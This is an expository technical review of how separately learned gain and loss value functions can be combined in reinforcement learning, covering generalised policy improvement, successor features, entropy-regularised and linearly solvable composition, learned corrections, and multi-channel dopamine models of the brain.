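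The thesis is less clear about which future each Q-function assumes. The chapter that introduces the agent specifies only that both learn by Q-learning. A later chapter gives update rules in which each function takes its maximum over all available actions, so each assumes that the agent will later choose actions by that function alone. This is appropriate for $Q_V$, because the agent does choose an action with the fewest expected violations at every step. For $Q_R$ it is the mistake at the detour, because the values include rewards that the agent could collect only by breaking norms. The target for $Q_R$ should use the best reward among the actions with the fewest expected violations under $Q_V$.

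The later chapter's rule for $Q_V$ also passes back the worst single violation of each norm instead of adding violations up. Once the agent cannot avoid breaking a norm at some point, every action has a value of −1 for that norm, and breaking it again does not lower that value further. Alcaraz offers an alternative that adds violations up.

The taxi nevertheless did well in tests on a small grid, where it had to collect a passenger without stopping illegally, speeding or driving on the pavement. It earned 77 of a possible 79 in one version and the full 140.5 in another, with no violations. The printed update rules could have led it to linger beside a passenger it was not allowed to pick up. Perhaps the program chose the next action differently, or the layout kept the permitted actions correctly ranked even though their values were wrong.

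In the second version, the taxi delayed collecting its passenger until evening, when an exception let it drive fast. Alcaraz calls such behaviour *norm avoidance*. Correct learning targets would not prevent it, because the supervisor records no violation.

Lexicographic choice is also sensitive to small errors in the estimated losses. If two actions have no true loss but their estimates are 0.001 and 0.002, the agent takes the first even if the second has a hundred times the gain. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* found that noisy Q-values seriously affect the stability and convergence of methods that learn several objectives. Alcaraz's remedy is to keep every action whose $Q_V$ is within a tolerance δ of the best.

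A large tolerance works like the fixed loss threshold at the five shortcuts. In another test, Alcaraz set δ to 1, and the taxi cut across the pavement once to save time. Alcaraz describes this setting as tolerating one violation, but the agent applies the full tolerance again at every step, so it could have cut across again at the next opportunity.

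## Combination rules that carry a guarantee

A designer may have a gain channel and a loss channel that learned separately, each for its own best policy, and may not want to retrain them. Subtracting one channel's values from the other's can lead to bad choices, but the two policies are still useful. If the agent evaluates each policy on both gains and losses, and subtracts each policy's losses from its gains before comparing the results, it is guaranteed to do at least as well as the better policy.

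### Subtract first, then compare

This rule comes from Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, who call it *generalised policy improvement*, or GPI. The agent stores several policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ and predicts the gains and losses that follow under each. It then takes the action with the highest value of

$$\max_i\big[Q^{\pi_i}_{\text{gain}}(s,a)-Q^{\pi_i}_{\text{loss}}(s,a)\big].$$

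The difference inside the brackets is exact, because both predictions assume the same future behaviour. At the three doors, the two stored policies give these values:

| Stored policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain-seeking | 20 − 30 = −10 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 3 |
| Loss-avoiding | 0 − 8 = −8 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 3 |
| Higher of the two | −8 | 10 | 3 |

The agent opens door B and gets 10, the best result.

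Separately trained channels do not contain all of these numbers. The gain channel has the 20 and the loss channel has the 8, but neither has the loss of 30 that the gain-seeking policy would incur. The agent has to learn the missing values, which is easier than learning a new policy because each target uses the stored policy's next action, and the agent can learn off-policy from old experience if that experience recorded both gains and losses.

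With this rule, the animal also crosses the hedge, where it would otherwise wait forever. Under the gain-seeking policy, crossing is worth 7 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. Under the loss-avoiding policy, which never crosses, waiting is worth 0. The higher value for each action is 7 for crossing and 6.3 for waiting, so the animal crosses.

### What the agent is sure to get

If the stored values are exact, the agent's policy π satisfies

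$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)\;\ge\;\max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

for every state and action. Policy improvement, which the hybrid reward architecture relies on, is the special case with one stored policy. The argument is much the same with several. In each new state, the rule considers the action that each $\pi_i$ would take, at no less than its value under $\pi_i$, and rejects it only for an action with a higher value.

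If each stored value can be off by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ), the same amount as with a single policy.

If the values are exact, the guarantee also means that the agent cannot wait forever without reward in a state where at least one stored policy would earn a positive total.

But the guarantee compares the agent only with its stored policies, and the best policy may be a compromise that isn't among them. In the example of the hedge with a gap, gain minus loss is 5 for pushing through, 7 for using the gap and 0 for going home. An animal at the hedge uses the gap, because no choices remain afterwards and both policies therefore give the same values. One step away, in the field, the animal is next to berries worth 5. Approaching the hedge is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 under the gain-seeking policy, which would then push through the thorns, and 0 under the loss-avoiding policy, which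 would go home. The animal therefore eats the berries, although approaching and then using the gap is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3.

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, found that GPI and summed values fail on different pairs of tasks. An agent on an 8 × 8 grid learned the tasks separately, then pursued them in pairs with equal weight. When one task rewarded going left and the other going right, GPI did well, while the agent that added values failed to commit to a direction. When the tasks rewarded going left and going up, adding values worked well because a diagonal move served both, and GPI often missed that move.

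Both methods failed on a third pair of tasks. In one corner, each task had a reward of 1, but in different places. In the opposite corner, both tasks had a reward of 0.75 in the same places. With equal weights, a place rewarded in only one task is worth 0.5 and a shared place is worth 0.75, so the agent should go to the shared rewards, but both of its stored policies lead to the other corner.

### New weights without new learning

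When the relative weight of losses changes, the agent can reuse its stored predictions. Put the gain and loss of each step into a list, $\phi_t=(g_t,\ell_t)$. The *successor features* of a policy are the discounted totals that it can expect for each entry:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi_t\Big],\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w.$$

For gain minus loss, the weights are *w* = (1, −1). A designer who wants losses to count three times as much changes them to (1, −3), and the agent can compute every stored policy's new value by multiplication.

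For the animal with a meal behind thorns, the two stored policies are enough to find the optimal value of approaching for any weight *w* on the loss. Approaching is worth 8.1 − 3.6*w* under the gain-seeking policy and 0 under the loss-avoiding one. The higher of these is the true optimum, including at the kink where they are equal, *w* = 2.25.

In general, the agent will fall short of the optimum by some amount. Barreto and colleagues limit this shortfall by how similar the new task is to one the agent has already solved. If the stored policies are optimal for weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the shortfall under new weights *w* is at most

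$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert w-w_j\rVert+\varepsilon\Big),$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of any step's feature list. This bound is often too loose to be useful. At the hedge where crossing brings a gain of 10 and a loss of 3, $\phi_{\max}$ is √109 ≈ 10.4. The gain-seeking policy is optimal for (1, 0) and the loss-avoiding one for (0, −1), and both are at a distance of 1 from (1, −1). With γ = 0.9 and exact values, the bound is about 209, although the most the animal can earn is 7 and GPI earns all of it. To bring the bound below 7, the designer would need a stored policy for weights within about 0.03 of the new ones.

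The method did much better in practice than this bound might suggest. Barreto and colleagues tested it in four rooms where an agent picked up objects on its way to a goal. The reward for each of three classes of object was between −1 and 1 and changed at random every 20,000 steps, so an object worth collecting in one task could be worth avoiding in the next. Over 250 tasks, the method's average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which roughly doubled the return of Q-learning.

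These results require the tasks to share an environment and a discount factor, and the reward to be a weighted sum of the features. Recent work relaxes some of these conditions. The "successor feature representations" described in *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) store how often each combination of features will occur, instead of each feature's total. An agent can then evaluate an old policy under a nonlinear reward, such as one that ignores any loss below 2. According to the paper, researchers have done little to analyse whether successor features converge when a network approximates them. The paper proves that its own training method converges under standard conditions.

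A new reward may also depend on something the stored features leave out, such as mud. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) splits a policy's value into the part its successor features can express and the Q-value of the remaining reward. The split is exact because both parts refer to the same policy, so the agent only needs to learn an extra channel for the mud. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) proves that an agent with the wrong estimated reward still loses nothing if its policy visits each state as often as the optimal policy would.

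A change in the environment is harder to handle. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) extends the bound to tasks whose dynamics differ, but adds two error terms. One measures how much the dynamics differ. The other arises because the stored predictions can reflect the new dynamics for only one step. Other learning agents can also change the environment. According to *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026), successor features in a team need information about the teammates to remain valid when their objectives change.

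### How wrong the plain sum can be

An agent cannot evaluate each policy on both rewards if its old experience recorded only one of them and it cannot collect more. The designer then has only the best gain and the least loss. Their difference is an upper bound on the true optimum, and Adamczyk and colleagues show how to calculate a lower bound. For a sum of channels, the lower bound is the summed value minus the largest total disagreement bonus that any policy could collect, where the bonus at each step is γ*D*.

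At the hedge, crossing ends the episode, so the agent can collect no bonuses and the value of 7 is exact. Waiting brings a bonus of 0.9 per step forever, which totals 9, so the true value of waiting lies between 9 − 9 = 0 and 9. It is 6.3, but because the range extends above 7, the agent cannot rule out waiting.

Adamczyk and colleagues also bound the shortfall of an agent that acts on the sum. Here that bound is even less informative, because it adds the possible error of 9 again at every step. If the animal waits once and then keeps following the sum, the bound is 81, while the real shortfall is 6.3.

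Their theory covers many other combinations of rewards. If a new task gives the larger of two existing tasks' rewards at each step, its optimal value is at least the larger of those tasks' optimal values. If it gives the smaller reward, its optimal value is at most the smaller of the two.

Bounds that are too wide for choosing actions can still help an agent learn. In a small grid world, Adamczyk and colleagues trained a network on a task that gave the larger of two rewards, and penalised the network whenever its estimate fell below the known lower bound. Violations of the bound disappeared sooner than with the other methods tested, and runs with fewer violations generally earned higher rewards. *Provably Efficient Reward Transfer in Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses bounds to discard actions before learning, as Singh and Cohn did. When rewards were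 combined nonlinearly, the method discarded fewer actions and lost its guarantee of optimality, but it still learned faster than the baselines.

### Policies that overlap

The bounds are easier to interpret when the policies choose actions partly at random. In *entropy-regularised* learning, the agent receives a bonus equal to a *temperature* α times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. The best policy then takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. It usually takes the best action, but also takes others that are nearly as good.

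Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, trained separate policies of this kind and averaged their Q-values. They prove that the average is never below the optimal value for the averaged reward, and that the gap depends on how far the policies diverge in later states. Their measure is the Rényi divergence of order ½,

$$D_{1/2}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_2)=-2\log\sum_a\sqrt{\pi_1(a\mid s)\,\pi_2(a\mid s)}.$$

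The divergence between the gain and loss policies is zero if they are identical and infinite if they have no action in common. To bound how far the summed value can exceed the true value, Haarnoja and colleagues treat this divergence as a reward and calculate how much of it an agent could collect by seeking out conflict between the policies. An agent can safely combine the two if they agree, or if the choices that matter for one make no difference to the other. If they conflict in states that the agent can reach, the sum may be far too high.

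We can calculate the error exactly for the three doors. The sum is twice the average, and doubling the average also doubles the combined agent's temperature. Behind door A, the gain policy favours pressing on, while the loss policy favours retreating. With one choice left, the sum overestimates the door's value by α times the divergence between the two policies.

| Temperature α in each channel | Overestimate of door A | Chance of a careless step behind door B |
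|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 20 | Close to 0 |
| 5 | 14.2 | 5% |
| 10 | 9.4 | 18% |

A higher temperature reduces the error by making the policies overlap more, but it also makes the agent choose worse actions more often. At α = 10, the average result behind door B falls from 10 to about 4.5.

Haarnoja and colleagues point out that two deterministic policies have infinite divergence unless they are identical, and conclude that such policies are poorly suited to composition. The divergence grows without limit as α approaches 0, but the overestimate equals α times the divergence and levels off at 20. This is the same disagreement behind door A that we found without an entropy bonus.

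Their own results suggest that the task matters at least as much as the temperature. They trained a simulated arm to push a cylinder to a given horizontal position, ignoring the vertical one, and separately to a given vertical position, ignoring the horizontal one. Adding the two sets of values let the arm push the cylinder to a specific point. On three such combinations, adding the values worked about as well as training on the combined task, even with an algorithm that learns deterministic policies. The two tasks hardly conflict, because the cylinder can be at both target positions at once.

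A test on a real robot arm came closer to combining a gain with a loss. One policy had learned to stack toy bricks and another to avoid an obstacle. The researchers ran each policy and their combination ten times with the obstacle in place. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time and stacked the bricks in three runs, while the avoidance policy never stacked them. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the bricks in all ten runs. However, the avoidance policy had also received rewards for moving towards the target brick. Staying still would have scored just as well on a pure loss channel, so the result doesn't show that adding one would work.

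### Exact addition for a different task

In one class of problems, separately learned optimal values can be combined exactly by adding their exponentials, but the combined task is not gain minus loss.

Todorov (2009), in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, starts from a system that moves by itself. From state *x* it goes to *x′* with a default probability *p*(*x′* | *x*). A controller can replace these probabilities with others, at a cost equal to the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the default. There is also a running cost *q*(*x*) in every state and a final cost *f*(*x*) where the episode ends. Let *v*(*x*) be the lowest expected total cost. The best new probabilities have a simple formula, and substituting it into the Bellman equation gives

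$$v(x)=q(x)-\log\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x)\,e^{-v(x')}.$$

Now define the *desirability* of a state as $z(x)=e^{-v(x)}$. The equation becomes

$$z(x)=e^{-q(x)}\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x)\,z(x').$$

This equation is linear in *z* and contains no maximum or minimum. Suppose several tasks have the same default behaviour, running costs and end states, and differ only in their final costs $f_k$. Any weighted sum of their desirabilities also satisfies the equation. The sum is therefore the exact solution for a task with the final cost

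$$f(x)=-\log\sum_k w_k\,e^{-f_k(x)}.$$

This final cost is a soft minimum, which is low wherever at least one of the original final costs is low, so the combined task is to achieve one goal *or* another. In Todorov's demonstration with a simulated arm and two targets, the combined controller moved the hand to one target or the other, depending on where the hand started, and could switch targets if something pushed the hand off course.

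For a gain and a loss, "or" is the wrong combination. Suppose an animal by default crosses a hedge or goes home with equal probability. In the gain task, crossing costs 0 and going home costs 10 for the missed meal. In the loss task, crossing costs 20 for the thorns and going home costs 0. The total is 20 for crossing and 10 for going home, so the animal should go home. With weights of ½, the soft minimum is about 0.69 for either choice, because each satisfies one of the two tasks. The animal therefore has no preference, and making the thorns a hundred times worse would not change this.

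Adding the costs *v* instead of the desirabilities underestimates the cost of the combined task, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. At the hedge, *v* is about 0.69 in each task, so the sum is about 1.39, but the true cost of the combined task is about 10.69.

A designer can still use the method to find the right policy by defining one component for each way the episode can end, instead of a gain task and a loss task. The designer works out the net cost of each ending, here 20 and 10, and uses $e^{-20}$ and $e^{-10}$ as the weights. The combined controller then almost always goes home. But the designer must net gains against losses before learning the combined solution, and the method covers only losses at the end of an episode. Thorns on the way to a meal belong in the running cost, which must be the same for every component.

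The class of problems is also narrow because the controller's cost must have the form above. In addition, the controls and the noise must act in the same subspace (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012, *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*), so a motor can push the system only in directions where random disturbances also push it.

Related methods combine goals with "and", "or" and "not", again by restricting how the tasks may differ. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (2026) tested two of these methods and varied the probability that the agent would slip. Both stayed close to the optimum when slips were rare and fell below it as slips became more common.

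### Learning what the sum gets wrong

An agent can also start from the sum and learn a correction. Haarnoja and colleagues ended their paper by asking for one, and Hunt and colleagues supplied it. Their *divergence correction* is exact in principle. Without the entropy bonus, the correction to subtract from the summed value $Q_\Sigma$ is

$$C(s,a)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i\max_{a'}Q_i^{*}(s',a')-\max_{a'}\big(Q_\Sigma(s',a')-C(s',a')\big)\Big].$$

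The first term in the brackets is the combined value of the channels if each could choose its own actions from the next state on. The second is the value a single agent can actually obtain from that state.

At the hedge, crossing needs no correction. For waiting, the correction starts at 0 and rises with each full update to 0.9, 1.71, 2.44 and finally 2.7. This lowers the corrected value of waiting from 9 to the true 6.3, through the same steps as when the animal learned under the arbitrator's choice. The steps match because learning the correction amounts to solving the combined task with the sum as a first guess. Learning the correction saves effort only if that guess is good or the correction is easy to learn.

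Hunt and colleagues found that the correction could usually be learned in simulated control tasks. They recreated the situation with separate rewards in some places and slightly smaller shared rewards elsewhere. The corrected agent found the shared rewards when controlling a moving point, a jointed arm, a jumping ball and an ant-like robot. A network trained directly on the combined rewards did well with the point but did not learn a good policy for the ant. But the correction depends on the relative weights of the tasks, so they had to train a network that covered the whole range of weights. They expect the correction to be much harder to learn with more than two tasks.

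Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, use a less specialised version. They keep the combined values fixed and add a neural network δ, so that the estimate is

$$Q^{*}(s,a)\approx\sum_iQ_i^{*}(s_i,a)+\delta(s,a).$$

The network learns from the ordinary Q-learning target for the full task. Each $s_i$ can be a small part of the state, while δ takes the whole state as input.

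The first test was a fishery with ten boats, where a commissioner decides each season what share of the local fish every boat may catch. A policy trained for one boat does not account for the other boats' effect on the shared stock. Adding up ten copies of its values gave a score of 12.62, barely better than the 12.47 from always allowing 30%. With the correction, the score rose to 13.9. Ten networks trained on the full state and the shared reward scored 13.7. All the learning methods had the same budget of 160,000 samples, of which the correction used 60,000. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra information, since the original values used only the number of fish near one boat. The test also differs from the gain and loss case, because the boats have separate actions and compete for a shared stock, while a gain channel and a loss channel conflict over a single action.

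In the second test, a car had to pass a crosswalk where an obstacle hid some of the pedestrians. The reward was 1 for getting through and −1 for a collision. Bouton and colleagues trained a value function for a single pedestrian, applied it to each one present, and took either the sum or the minimum of the results. For each method, they report the fastest policy that had no collisions in 1,000 simulations.

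| Method | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over pedestrians | 10.06 s | 9.84 s |
| Minimum over pedestrians | 9.65 s | 8.38 s |
| One network for the full task | 10.70 s | |

The minimum suits this task better than the sum. Each pedestrian's value function includes the reward for getting through, so with ten pedestrians the sum counts that reward ten times. The minimum counts it once and focuses on the pedestrian most at risk. The learned correction improved both methods but helped the minimum more, so the choice of starting point still mattered. The times probably make all the methods look slightly better than they are, because the researchers picked the fastest collision-free policy from many training runs. Zero collisions in 1,000 simulations is also consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3%.

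Bouton and colleagues don't prove that the correction converges. They warn that it could settle on a poor solution, and that it starts out random and may make the agent worse during training. One safeguard is to keep the corrected value within known limits. If the stored values are exact, the true optimum is at least the GPI value and at most the sum. Hunt and colleagues apply the lower limit to an approximate correction that takes less computation, using the GPI value whenever it is higher than the corrected value. In the door example, the two limits fix the value of B at 10 but allow any value from −8 to 12 for A, so a badly trained correction could still make the agent open door A.

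## What the result means for models of the brain with several value signals

Several theories hold that the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward or punishment and then combines the values. As in a machine, whether a plain sum is exact depends on which later behaviour each value's learning target refers to. A machine's designer chooses that behaviour, but researchers studying a brain have to infer it from choices and recordings, and most of the experiments behind these theories were too short for them to do so.

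### One value for each need

Much of this work concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague proposed that brief changes in the activity of dopamine neurons signal a prediction error, rising when things turn out better than expected and falling when they turn out worse. The striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives much of this dopamine, would use the signal to update its values. The original theory has a single prediction error and a single value.

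Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, give each type of reward its own error and its own value. For reward type *i*, such as food or water, the error after a step from state *s* to state *s′* is

$$\delta_i=r_i+\gamma V_i(s')-V_i(s),$$

and the animal acts on the weighted sum $\sum_i w_iV_i(s)$. The weights reflect its current needs, so a hungry animal gives food a large weight.

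The next state *s′* is the one the animal actually reaches, so every value describes the animal's current behaviour, and the weighted sum is exact for that behaviour. When its needs change, the animal can immediately apply the new weights to the stored values. As with successor features for a single stored policy, this gives the exact value of its old behaviour, but not the value of the best behaviour under the new weights.

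Suppose an animal can enter a clearing and from there go to a bush with food worth 10 or a stream with water worth 10, but not both, with no discounting. During a long hungry spell it always goes to the bush, so it learns a food value of 10 and a water value of 0 for entering. Then the animal becomes thirsty, and all the weight moves from food to water. The value of entering drops to 0 at once, which is correct for an animal that will go to the bush, but this animal could now go to the stream and get 10. If a puddle outside the clearing is worth 2, the animal drinks from it instead. It discovers its mistake only if it happens to enter the clearing.

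With channel-greedy values, the water value of entering would stay at 10 however long the animal kept eating. But these values fail when both needs matter at once. If food and water each have a weight of ½, and a melon outside the clearing is worth 6 as food and 6 as water, the melon scores 6. Entering scores ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10, so the animal goes in, reaches either the bush or the stream, and gets 5.

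Gain and loss values for the joint policy can be summed, but they go out of date whenever changing needs alter the weights. A designer with fixed weights doesn't have this problem.

The data that Millidge and colleagues modelled do not show which kind of value the brain uses. Their model reproduces the result of an experiment by Robinson and Berridge, in which rats had learned to shrink from a lever that signalled very salty water but approached it as soon as they were short of salt. They also reanalysed recordings from dopamine neurons in one monkey and found that some neurons responded more to cues for food and others more to cues for drink. This is modest evidence for separate channels. But Mahajan and Seymour (2025) point out in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* that such modelling has covered only one-step tasks. In these tasks, all the competing learning rules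 just move the prediction towards the outcome, because there is no later behaviour to make assumptions about.

*Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* models people navigating in virtual reality, using a separate module for each goal. The researchers estimated a reward and a discount factor for each module from people's movements, and the model reproduced the behaviour of different participants under different instructions. If the discount factors differ, however, the modules' values do not add up exactly, so even in a longer task like this one, a sum can fit people's behaviour without being an exact value.

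### A penalty for leaving the default policy

Mahajan and Seymour look for values that survive a change of needs and still combine correctly. They propose that dopamine serves reward minus a penalty for departing from a default policy $\pi_d$:

$$G_t=\sum_k\gamma^k\Big[r_{t+k}-\tau\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_{t+k})\,\|\,\pi_d(\cdot\mid s_{t+k})\big)\Big].$$

The default may be random behaviour or the animal's habits, and τ sets the size of the penalty. Each channel learns by a form of Q-learning in which a soft maximum replaces the ordinary one:

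$$V_i(s)=\tau\log\sum_a\pi_d(a\mid s)\,e^{Q_i(s,a)/\tau}.$$

This is the value for an animal that favours the best actions for reward *i* alone, and pays for departing from the default. The channels are therefore still greedy, in a softened form, and adding them is still not exact. Mahajan and Seymour's main proposal is to combine them by another soft maximum,

$$Q(s,a)=\tau\log\sum_i w_i\,e^{Q_i(s,a)/\tau},$$

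which is the linearly solvable composition described in the previous section. It can be exact, but for a task whose reward is the soft maximum of the separate rewards.

The clearing shows how much this changes the task. If τ is 1 and the default inside the clearing is a coin toss, entering is worth about 9.3 in each channel and also in the combination. The melon is worth 6, so the animal goes in. This is the right choice if the aim is the soft maximum, which counts 10 of food and no water as 9.3. If the aim is the equally weighted sum, the animal makes the same mistake as before and gets 5 instead of 6. The change is more serious for gains and losses, because a soft maximum almost ignores the size of a large loss.

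The rule is also exact under narrower conditions than Mahajan and Seymour suggest. They state it for rewards at any step, but exactness still generally requires Todorov's condition that the tasks differ only in their final rewards. Suppose a path without choices brings 10 of one juice on the first step and 10 of another on the second. Each channel has a value of 10 at the start, so the rule gives a combined value of 10. But the combined reward is about 9.3 on each step, or 18.6 in total. Exactness also requires that future rewards not be discounted.

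The first simulation is a two-step task with two juices. The left path leads to the largest amount of juice 1 and the right path to the largest amount of juice 2. When the juices are weighted equally, the best plan after going left is worth 3.5 and the best plan after going right is worth 4.5. Adding the channel-greedy values gives 5 for both paths, so the agent chooses left and right equally often, however random its choices are. Both sums are overestimates, as the general inequality requires. The soft combination matched the best behaviour for its own combined reward.

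Mahajan and Seymour attribute the channel-greedy method to Russell and Zimdars, who argued against it. Mahajan and Seymour also tested a Sarsa agent with a channel for each juice, and it had the same problem as the thirsty animal at the clearing. When the weights kept switching between the juices, the agent's values for one juice deteriorated while it pursued the other. The values in soft Q-learning stayed stable. Scaling each channel's prediction error by its current weight, as in another version of the reward-bases model, made the Sarsa values steadier but did not fully remove the interference.

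The interference they attribute to on-policy learning also occurs in off-policy learning. In decomposed reward Q-learning, which is off-policy, each channel learns from the action with the highest weighted sum of values. If changing the weights changes which action that is, the old values become outdated. A channel avoids interference only if its learning target does not depend on the current weights.

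The second simulation used a grid of four rooms with three goals worth 5 each and a penalty of 0.01 per step. The goal that mattered changed every 1,000 episodes. Over 30 runs, soft Q-learning earned the most reward. An agent with a *successor representation*, which predicts how often it will visit each state under its current policy, was the worst at returning to an earlier goal. After long training on another goal, it needed orders of magnitude more steps than the agents with separate values. These results are good evidence that greedy channels help when priorities switch, but weaker evidence for the combination rule, because an agent that pursues one goal at a time hardly needs to combine anything.

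The stability also depends on the default policy, which was random in these comparisons. Elsewhere in the paper, the default slowly follows the agent's recent behaviour, so the penalty acts like a habit. Mahajan and Seymour use this version to explain dopamine signals that seem to reflect unexpected actions. But a default that follows behaviour makes every channel depend on past needs, which brings back some of the interference. If a long hungry spell has made the default policy choose the bush 99 times in 100, the water value of entering the clearing falls from 9.3 to about 5.4.

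The theory has also been applied to threats. When mice investigate a new object, dopamine in the tail of the striatum rises as they retreat but not as they approach. A simulation reproduces this difference by combining two value functions, one that starts out negative near the object and one that starts out neutral, with weights set by the agent's belief that it is under threat. The negative value function alone does not reproduce the difference. Adding the two values works as well as taking their soft maximum, and so does learning the values on-policy. The result therefore supports weights that change with the agent's belief, but it doesn't show whether the values predict outcomes under the agent's actual policy or under a different one.

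Mahajan and Seymour concede that their theory cannot explain why an animal's bodily state changes its prediction errors, since every channel in the model learns equally at all times. They also acknowledge early studies suggesting that dopamine follows an on-policy rule like Sarsa, but reply that the monkeys in those studies were overtrained, so the signals may not have been driving any learning. They accept that the soft maximum can fit people's behaviour poorly when the task is explicitly to maximise a weighted sum.

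### A learned urge to withdraw

Another theory adds a fear signal to ordinary values without treating the two as parts of one reward. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* combines an *instrumental* system, which learns the value of actions, with a *Pavlovian* one, which learns to expect pain in a situation and automatically favours withdrawal. As Mahajan sets out in a doctoral thesis, the instrumental values *Q* come from Q-learning on the total reward, including pain. The fear value $V_p(s)$ is the discounted pain that follows from state *s* under the agent's actual behaviour. An action's score is

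$$(1-\omega)\,Q(s,a)+\omega\,V_p(s)$$

if it is a withdrawal, and $(1-\omega)\,Q(s,a)$ otherwise. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the fear.

This sum is not an exact value, nor is it meant to be one. It counts pain twice, once in *Q* and once in the fear value. The two parts also describe different futures, because *Q* refers to an agent that will later make the best choices without any fear, whereas $V_p$ refers to the fearful agent itself. (MaxPain's loss value describes neither, since it predicts the worst that could happen.)

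For the animal at the hedge, crossing brings a gain of 10 and a loss of 3, and going home counts as withdrawal. If it has always crossed, its fear value is 3. Crossing then scores 7(1 − ω) and going home scores 3ω, so the animal wrongly goes home when ω is above 0.7. Each time it goes home without pain, the fear value falls. With ω = 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.1, six withdrawals are enough to make it cross again. The researchers call the fear memory "un-erasable" because later rewards cannot cancel it, but avoidance can still reduce it, at least in their equations.

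One test of the model used a grid where the goal gave a reward of 1, each painful cell gave a penalty of 0.1, and one move in ten went astray. Up to ω = 0.5, stronger fear reduced the total pain over 1,000 episodes but increased the number of steps. At ω = 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures because it kept away from the goal, which would have ended the episode. In a T-shaped maze, a reward of 1 lay behind cells with penalties totalling at least 0.5, and a reward of 0.1 lay on the safe side. An agent without fear chose the two rewards about equally often, since discounting made them nearly equal in value. With stronger fear, the agent favoured the small, safe reward and learned less about the route to the large one.

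A fixed ω therefore trades efficiency for safety. Instead, ω can vary with uncertainty. The agent keeps a running average Ω of the absolute size of its prediction errors and sets ω = min(κΩ, 1), where κ is a constant. Surprises make it more cautious, and the caution fades as it learns. In the grid, this agent was almost as safe as the one with ω = 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. The researchers tuned κ and the averaging rate separately for each environment, and claim only that some setting eases the trade-off. They also acknowledge that a single system with greater sensitivity to punishment might behave similarly.

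Researchers looked for a flexible fear in people by having 28 healthy volunteers make 240 choices each in virtual reality. On every trial, a jellyfish appeared in one of four colours, and the volunteer either touched it or pulled back. For two colours, the correct response avoided a painful shock 80% of the time. For the other two, shocks came half the time whatever the volunteer did in the first half of the experiment, but in the second half the correct response began to prevent shocks for these colours too. Volunteers received 89 shocks on average, compared with 120 expected by chance.

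The researchers then compared four models by how well they should predict new data. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Choices | Choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Learning only | 8,201.5 | 12,539.1 |
| With a general bias to approach or withdraw | 7,960.0 | 12,303.0 |
| With a fixed fear weight as well | 7,947.8 | 12,296.4 |
| With a fear weight that follows uncertainty | 7,863.8 | 12,205.5 |

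Most of the improvement comes from the general bias, which for most people was towards approach. A fixed fear weight adds little, while a flexible one adds noticeably more. However, direct measures of the behaviour did not show the effect. The withdrawal bias in choices narrowly missed significance (p = 0.0504), and its predicted decline was not significant in choices (p = 0.76) or reaction times (p = 0.15). The shocks also only became more controllable during the experiment, so the flexible weight might partly reflect practice or the passage of time. The researchers call for a version of the experiment in which some colours become less predictable.

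Because each trial ended after a single choice, the experiment can provide evidence that the weight on fear changes, but it cannot show which future the fear value describes.

### Telling the two kinds of channel apart

An experiment could do so with the clearing, the puddle and the melon. Researchers would let the animal learn where everything is, keep it hungry for a long time, then make it thirsty and record its first choice. Separately, they would let it learn with both needs equally strong and offer it the melon.

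| How the brain values entering the clearing | First choice when thirsty: clearing or puddle | Choice with equal needs: clearing or melon |
|---|---|---|
| Channels trained on the joint policy | Puddle | Melon |
| Channel-greedy values, added | Clearing | Clearing |
| Fresh planning | Clearing | Melon |

Both tests are necessary, because an animal that plans ahead would pass each of them without using stored channel values. Generalised policy improvement would look like planning here, provided the animal had stored both habits, going to the bush and going to the stream. Mahajan and Seymour's soft maximum would look like added channel-greedy values.

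Recordings could answer this more directly. Suppose researchers found dopamine neurons that respond only to water. After an animal switches from thirst to hunger and starts choosing the bush, a water channel trained on the joint policy should produce negative errors, because the predicted water no longer arrives. These errors should shrink over repeated visits as the water value falls. A channel-greedy water value should produce no such errors, because the stream is still there and the channel's best plan has not changed.

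Mahajan and Seymour say that a similar observation would refute their theory, namely clear interference between the values of different rewards when priorities change in a task of two or more steps. They interpret such interference as evidence for on-policy learning, but it would be evidence that the brain had learned values for the joint policy, whether on-policy or off-policy.

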